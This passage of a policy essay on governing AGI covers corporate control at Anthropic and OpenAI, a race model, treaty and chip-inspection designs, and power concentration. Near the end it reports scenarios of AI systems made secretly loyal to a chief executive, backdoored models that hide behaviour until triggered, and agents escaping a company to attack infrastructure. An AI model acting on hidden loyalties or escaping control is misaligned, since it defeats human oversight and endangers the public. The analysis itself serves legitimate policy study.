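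The structure is better at protecting Anthropic from outside investors than at protecting the public from Anthropic. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over safety, the founders and employees could join forces against the trust. They would have a lot of money at stake, since each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion and employees hold an estimated $232 billion in total. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust and the founders' agreement helped Anthropic delay releasing its Mythos model for several months, but notes that the company felt it was ahead at the time. Nobody yet knows what the trust would do if the founders disagreed with it.

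OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal powers may not be enough to control a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised its right to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and the company's staff, who held valuable equity, had pressured the board. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

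OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware secured changes to the plan during a review that lasted more than a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about a quarter of the company's stock. According to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), a separate class of shares gives the foundation the power to choose the company's directors, so it would keep that power even if it sold its stake.

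The two states also secured stronger rules on safety. An agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Foundation had to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair (WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*).

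On paper, this veto is stronger than anything Anthropic's trust has. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Another critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Bracy, who also campaigns on the issue, adds that OpenAI's charter does not define a safety or security decision, so people could dispute when the veto applies.

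Neither company gives the public a vote. The trustees and the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and no one outside can remove them for being too timid. Voters do elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can hold OpenAI to its commitments. But they represent only two states, and those commitments do not let them decide whether OpenAI should build AGI.

### Does the public have a claim?

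The best argument for public ownership is that the public already bears much of the risk. International Business Times reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident could cause damage so large that the company could not get insurance for it. If the company could not cover the damage itself, victims and taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss. This gives the public a good claim to a say in the company's decisions, as an owner would have.

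Sanders also argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". Companies trained their models on books, music and conversations from millions of people, and governments paid for much of the earlier research. This supports sharing the profits better than it supports taking control, since writers do not usually gain control of companies that learn from their books. It also implies that people outside the United States, who are most of humanity, should get a share, but Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

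The risk argument has the same gap, but it is still a strong reason for governments to have a veto. It is a weaker reason for them to own AGI, because a state has its own motives for taking risks. If a government owned the leading models, slowing down would weaken its military and reduce its income. It could also use the models on its citizens without a company's consent, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this worry is realistic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has warned that AI is more likely to lead to the world of George Orwell's *1984* than to that of *The Terminator*, because governments could use it to monitor people and control what they read. Sacks comes from an industry that would lose from nationalisation, but people who trust companies less than he does share this fear.

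### The Atomic Energy Commission

A public owner may also be slow to admit its mistakes. The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the government's nuclear monopoly in 1947. Once Congress let private companies into the field, the commission had to both promote the new industry and protect the public from it.

In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1965 scientists updated the study for larger reactors and found that the toll could reach 45,000. These were extreme cases that assumed the safety barriers would fail, so the commission had some reason to doubt them. But it kept the update from the public until 1973, when it faced the threat of a lawsuit, rather than publishing it and explaining its doubts. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems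 would work. The commission then tightened its rules.

The commission's record was worse at the plants it owned. At Hanford, in Washington state, contractors made plutonium for its bombs and released huge amounts of contaminated liquid into the ground. In 1949 the plant released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret military experiment, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986. Cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Military secrecy explains much of this, and private companies have hidden dangers too. But a secret AGI project would probably involve military-style secrecy as well.

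Public ownership seems to weaken regulation even without military secrets. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American clean air and safe drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. One likely reason is that taxpayers pay a public body's fines, and its managers can often appeal to politicians for help.

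In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its duties to two new agencies, one to regulate civilian nuclear power and one to develop energy technology and run the weapons plants. Sanders's two bills would similarly split the duties for AI between a commission that holds the shares and a new department that regulates the companies. The president would nominate the leaders of both.

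## Keeping control when states compete

A country could regulate or own all of its AI companies and still not control AGI, because another country might go on building it. The leading country, like a leading company, can delay a dangerous model only for as long as its lead lasts. A government can pass a law to hold back competing companies, but no authority can impose one on the United States and China. They would have to agree to hold back, and each would want proof that the other was doing so.

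### A race between two states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety precautions slow teams down. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

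A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose state A has a capability of 0.8, state B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If both chose complete safety, A would win by −0.2 to −0.5. But B could then lower its safety to just under 0.7 and win. That would be worth almost 0.7 to B, compared with 0.5 if it let A succeed. A therefore has to lower its own safety until B gains nothing by undercutting it, which happens at

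s = lead / e = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

B could now win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth no more to B than letting A win, since 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.3. So A wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the formula gives more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

The chance of disaster rises quickly when the race is close or the rivals are hostile:

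| Leader's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In the example, an agreement to take full precautions would leave both states better off. A's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and B's from 0.3 to 0.5. But B could get almost 0.7 by cheating if A didn't notice, so A would want a way to check.

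Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each of two states has a capability that is a random number between 0 and 1. With enmity at 1, the average risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither state knows either capability, and 67 percent whether each knows only its own or both capabilities. With enmity at 0.5, the risk is 0 percent if they know neither, 56 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A state has a reason to take risks with safety if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. More competitors also usually add to the danger. With five states that know all the capabilities and enmity at 1, the risk is 83 percent.

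These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows development, that only the first AI matters, and that governments judge the risk correctly. A government that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the model predicts. A government would have less reason to race if it doubted that AGI would be decisive.

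### Who enforces the rules, and when

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and when. The enforcers may be private bodies, national governments or international bodies, and they may act while developers are building the technology, while it is spreading, or once people use it.

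Professional norms like Asilomar's can work when everyone mainly needs to know what the others will do. They fail when someone can gain a lot by breaking them. For AI in the hands of states' armed forces, Emery-Xu and colleagues think only four arrangements might work:

- States stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use, an arrangement they call NPT+ after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
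- States or an international body closely monitor AI development everywhere.
- One international organisation controls the most advanced AI.
- One country or company gets so far ahead that it dominates without anyone's agreement.

Only the first has a strong precedent among multilateral arrangements. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They see one advantage in AI's case, because companies build most of it and governments can fine companies. But states may take over more of the work once they realise how powerful AI is.

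### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A group of advisers including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bombs, had concluded that inspections alone would not work. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for weapons, so inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. The group proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Operating such a plant outside the authority would be a violation, whatever the plant's purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have time to respond.

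Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added that countries caught cheating must be punished and that no government could veto the punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy its bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto because it expected to lose most votes. At the end of December, a UN commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

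Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's schedule would have let the Americans keep their bombs while inspectors mapped Soviet industry, while the Soviet schedule would have made the Americans disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. A different schedule might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a rapid bomb programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet plants. With AGI, the leading country would likewise not want to give up its lead before inspections worked, and the country behind would not want inspections that kept it in second place.

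The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was less ambitious. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

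Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies that didn't build their own. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly visited sites Iraq had declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are among the nine, never joined.

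A similar treaty for AGI could limit the number of competitors, but it would let the United States and China keep racing. In the model, cutting the number of hostile, fully informed teams from five to two lowers the risk of disaster only from 83 to 67 percent.

### Designs for AGI

Proposals for AGI borrow from this history in different ways.

| | Compute treaty | Inspectorate | Joint project | Threatened sabotage |
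|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | Countries that want to trade in chips and AI | A group of founding countries, then others | Nobody |
| What do members verify? | Chips, training runs and some research | Whether each country enforces safety standards | That no member runs a rival project | Nothing by agreement |
| How do they find cheating? | Chip records, inspections, spies and whistleblowers | Audits of national regulators | Shared staff and checks on chips | Spying |
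| What follows? | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | Loss of trade | Loss of access to the project's AI | Cyberattacks, then possibly physical attacks |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft compute treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. Members would also have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would reach the cap in

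10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train another as large as today's best. MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

An inspectorate would let development continue under common standards. OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the IAEA in 2023. That year Robert Trager and several colleagues proposed an inspectorate that would certify countries and leave each government to police its own companies. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them chips. The United States similarly bars airlines that do not meet its safety standards. The threat of losing trade is strong against a small country that depends on it, but much weaker against the United States or China, which have huge markets of their own.

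People who want a joint AGI project often cite CERN, the physics laboratory that 12 European countries founded in 1954. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Openness suits particle physics, but publishing the weights of an AGI would spread the danger.

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, may be a better model. The United States and ten other governments founded it in 1964. Votes depended on investment, so the United States began with about 61 percent of them, and its share fell as more than a hundred countries joined. This gave other countries a reason to join without requiring the United States to give up control at the start. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025 that a project led by the United States could develop AGI on similar terms. However,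 the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik. If China did the same with AGI, the project would turn a race between companies into one between two blocs.

The fourth design needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. A state might start by hacking a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. They argue that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying to dominate, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

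Deterrence works best when everyone can see the forbidden act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but people outside a company may not notice when its models begin to speed up its research. METR could measure that effect at Anthropic only with the company's cooperation. A state that relied on spies might strike too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to reduce this risk by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

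### What inspectors could check

All of these designs depend on finding out what rivals are doing, and advanced chips are the best place to start. So few factories make them that inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a data centre. Satellites can spot large data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results matched the snapshots.

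They would not need to examine every chip. If a secret project used 1 percent of the chips in a country's declared data centres, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

If the project used only 0.1 percent, they would have to check about 3,000.

Random checks are useless for chips that inspectors don't know about. Companies have already bought millions of chips without such a record, and smugglers have moved some into China. American export controls keep the most advanced chips scarce there but also give China a reason to make its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the best chips they are allowed to import because China is building its own supply. Foreign inspectors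 could not track Chinese-made chips without Beijing's help.

Better training methods also weaken a cap on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.6 × 10^22 four years later, one sixty-fourth as many. MIRI's hidden cluster of 16 chips could then train it in four weeks instead of five years. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, but inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to detect such research.

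Governments may refuse inspections that could expose secrets. A country can let inspectors count its missiles without making them less useful, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know about it. They also write that great powers have not accepted inspections as intrusive as the IAEA's. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles is a partial exception. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors lived next to one in Utah. But both countries had other missiles that could do much the same job, and nobody has a substitute for AGI.

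### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the international arrangements made in 2026 comes close to these designs. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi had agreed later that month to hold another round in November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

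The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call.

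Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

China was vaguer, saying that AI must remain under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The understanding Bessent described is broader than the one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. However, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding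 would work or who would monitor it.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

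British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on companies, and benefits for the public. Burnham hopes leaders will agree to the compact in Manchester in November 2027, though he has also said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

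His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to apply (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). The G20 already has AI principles from 2019, but they are non-binding (Turobov, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, 2025). The compact would also need American and Chinese support, and few people know what form it would take (enikos.gr, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*). Without the two leading AI powers, it would resemble the Cartagena Protocol, which several major exporters of GM crops never joined. American support is far from certain, since the United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit and did not join its declaration, which covered AI (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*).

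The United Nations includes nearly every country but has even less power over AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created its panel of AI experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without telling governments what to do, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They could still help countries agree about the risks, which would make a later treaty easier to negotiate.

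AI company employees also wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Employees can sometimes change what a company does. After thousands of Google staff protested its work on a Pentagon drone programme in 2018, the company let the project lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025.

The Shenzhen understanding is a statement of intent, the compact is a proposal, and the UN bodies and the employees can only advise, so none of them binds anyone. American chip controls do have legal force, but they are one country's rules for companies and don't limit American AI. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

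### Is agreement possible, and whom would it favour?

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Statements from both countries support his view. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises China on AI strategy, rejected the American companies' calls to slow down, telling a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount".

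A large lead is a poor reason to refuse to slow down, since a country a year ahead could spend several months on safety and still be first. Trump may also be overestimating the lead. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that openly available models, many of which are Chinese, are at most a few months behind the best. Based on the model of the race, one that close would probably be more dangerous, and both sides would gain more from an agreement.

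Confidence may still make an agreement less likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states accept limits more readily when they don't know who would win, while a likely winner prefers rules that keep others out. Chan thinks Trump's confidence makes him more willing to talk. Both could be right, because a leader gives up much less by talking than by accepting limits.

The Chinese position also leaves some room for agreement. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei has a similar concern about recursive self-improvement. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting.

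The most serious objection is that an agreement would favour authoritarian states. In a democracy, journalists, courts and employees might expose a government that cheated, whereas a state that controls all of these could hide a project more easily. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, for example, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing it. Amodei opposes a pause on AI mainly because he thinks it would favour authoritarian states.

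This argument is strong against trusting a promise that nobody can check, but weaker against an agreement with inspections. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. The United States withdrew in 2019 after concluding that Russia had built a banned missile. It had detected the violation but could not make Russia stop, which suggests that an AGI treaty would need penalties that members agreed on in advance.

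Authoritarian leaders also have reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, since it would threaten their power too. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the US to make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The statement didn't require him to do anything, but Gong suggested an easy way to test whether both governments mean it, which is to have them agree on a definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents that each must report to the other.

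## Restraining whoever holds the controls

Companies would have reason to capture an agency powerful enough to stop AGI, because they could use it against their competitors. In 1935 the US Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railways, decide who could run long-distance lorries. Established hauliers could object to new applicants, and for decades the commission protected them from competition.

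Governments can also turn legal powers against their opponents. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had a state of emergency declared in June 1975, two weeks after a court annulled her election to parliament. Her government censored the press, postponed elections and jailed about 100,000 people without trial. She called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The case against central control of AGI is strongest if a future ruler who controlled it would never have to risk losing an election.

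### Soldiers who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators out. Less than three hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said that protesters and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police had made that vote possible.

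Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove this check. If AI could do all these jobs, a leader could replace the people with systems that obeyed only him. Strikes would then achieve little, and he could eventually replace his accomplices too.

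This could begin without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is arming. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots would carry out an illegal order.

Forethought also describes two ways people inside an AI company could seize power. The chief executive could order AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until systems loyal to him were running an army. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when plotters could keep other units from intervening.

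All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges, and the first two routes also require armies and governments to hand important work to it. The evidence so far is limited. Researchers have trained models that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears, but this is far from a model that helps to overthrow a government. The argument doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, because a model that reliably does what its owner wants, though safer in most respects, is also what someone planning a coup would need.

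### Rulers who no longer need workers

Carvalho makes an economic version of this argument. European elites gave ordinary people the vote and a share of the wealth partly because riots and strikes would have stopped production. They also paid for schools and hospitals because they needed healthy, skilled workers. If AI and robots did the work, these reasons would disappear.

He considers the result worse than feudalism, because a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, whereas a rich family with advanced robots might need nobody. Suppose the family owns a car factory and spends the profits on food, cooks and gardeners. It pays tax on its profits and purchases, and its staff pay tax on their wages. If it converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house, there are no sales or wages to tax, so the state loses revenue just as unemployed people need more help.

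Cheap, widely available AI would weaken the leading AI companies, but it would not remove this danger, because people with capital could still use it to replace workers. AI can also make unrest less of a threat to rulers. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests, and that the systems reduced later unrest.

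Carvalho admits that this worst case is speculative. Oil states are a rough test of it, because their governments can live off oil revenue instead of taxing workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, oil-rich autocracies have been less likely than others to become democracies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less, especially if those institutions already exist. Norway's example is weaker evidence about AGI, because the country still needs its people to work and serve in its army.

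### The danger of leaving control dispersed

Spreading power among many people is also dangerous if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, representing beneficial inventions, or grey, representing those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that physicists in 1933 had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the ingredients.

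Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

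- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this destructive minority. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still get through, so the police would have to be almost perfect.

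Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitored in real time. If the AI flagged something suspicious, an officer would look at the video and could send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the tags cost about $140 per person a year. Every country would have to take part, and he compares a country that refused, even to protect its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

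Bostrom does not recommend this system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. He also warns that surveillance could help a despotic government put down a rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Building the system and leaving it switched off would still be risky, because it would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

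For now, controlling AGI would require much less surveillance than this, because inspectors could watch data centres instead of private homes. But as training gets cheaper, an agency that began by watching a few companies would have a reason to watch more and more people.

People could also lose control without a coup or a terrorist attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can take business from one that does not, and a government that relies on AI may do better than its rivals. Each of these decisions makes sense to the people who make it, but together they reduce the public's influence. Even owners and ministers might lose control, because those who insisted on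 making their own decisions would fall behind those who let AI decide.

Societies have restrained this kind of competition before. Laws against child labour, for example, stopped employers who refused to hire children from being undercut by those who did. But reformers won many of those laws while workers could strike and governments needed their votes. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, people will have to pass similar limits on AI before they lose that leverage.

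### What decides between these arguments

A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Forethought wants governments to avoid a single central AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers. Carvalho calls for tougher competition policy and for democracies outside the United States to build their own AI. Both sets of proposals would make it harder for one group to dominate, but they would also preserve the competition that worries Kulveit and his colleagues. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more competitors usually meant a higher risk of disaster. Bostrom's remedies of strong policing and global government would create powerful institutions that a group might want to seize.

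A simple comparison shows which assumptions matter. Let q be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if control stays dispersed, r the share of those catastrophes that a central controller would prevent, and L the harm from one. Let c be the yearly chance that someone captures the controller, and T the harm that would follow. Central control then reduces the expected harm if

r × q × L > c × T.

Suppose q is 1 percent and r is 80 percent. If capture would be as bad as a catastrophe, central control is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below 0.8 percent a year. If capture would be four times as bad, perhaps because the new rulers could never be removed, the limit falls to 0.2 percent.

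Nobody knows the real numbers. Bostrom's argument is strongest if many people could cause a catastrophe and defences are weak, which makes q large. Forethought's is strongest if AI can do the enforcers' jobs, which makes c and T large. A good safeguard reduces the chance or the harm of capture without making the controller much worse at preventing catastrophes.

The risk of abuse also depends on the kind of power an institution holds. Someone who captured an agency that could only stop training would not gain a powerful AI to use against the public, whereas a government that had nationalised AGI would already have one.

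### Alternatives to a central controller

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies oversee AI companies instead of a central regulator. A government commission would license several of these bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. If a developer joined, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue it for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

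Ball thinks that a central regulator would tend to defer to the companies' expertise. He worries even more that it would become a chokepoint where doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professionals could lobby against AI products that compete with them. Like Hayek, who thought no central board could gather all the knowledge it needed, he expects competing bodies to find better methods than a single authority would.

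Companies that can choose their auditor may pick a lenient one, which was the problem with Gujarat's pollution audits. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a certifying body's licence for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its legal protection, so careful developers would avoid lax bodies. But this threat depends on the commission's willingness to carry it out, and the commission might hesitate to punish careful developers along with careless ones.

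The system could make AI companies more careful, but it could not stop a dangerous project. A company can decline to join, and the worst penalty for a company that joins is losing its protection. Ball accepts this limit. He thinks absolute control of AI is unachievable and aims for "a modicum of order". He would also keep companies liable for their own use of their models, so his scheme would not shield OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face breach, though the victims could sue only after the damage was done.

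Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wants faster development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, indoor air filters and software that engineers can prove to be free of certain flaws. These defenses make it less dangerous for many people to have a powerful technology, and they don't require putting anyone in charge of it. If most buildings filtered viruses out of the air, an engineered disease would spread less, and governments would have less reason to watch every biologist.

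Defensive acceleration works only if the defences arrive in time, and defences such as air filters are no use against an AI system that has got out of control. To address this, Buterin suggested in January 2025 an emergency brake that could cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover either all the chips or none. The brake could stop a technology, but it is a form of central control, which shows how hard such control is to avoid in an emergency.

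Bostrom has argued since 2002 for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues listed three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that can replace it. Research funders can speed up a technology without anyone's permission, but slowing one requires the power to withhold money or approval. According to Bostrom, such measures protect against only some dangers, and the protection might be temporary.

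### An agency that can halt training

Suppose the United States, China and several other countries create an agency by treaty. It can inspect any large data centre on their territory and order the owner to stop a training run, but it cannot own models or use them for anything except testing. The most dangerous misuse of this agency would be for a president to persuade it to stop training runs at every company except one. That company would then have the exclusive access to powerful AI that Forethought warns about.

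Divided authority makes this harder. Suppose the agency has three panels, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being captured. A captured panel would vote for unjustified halts and against justified ones.

| Panels needed for a halt | Chance that captured panels could impose an unjustified halt | Chance that they could block a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
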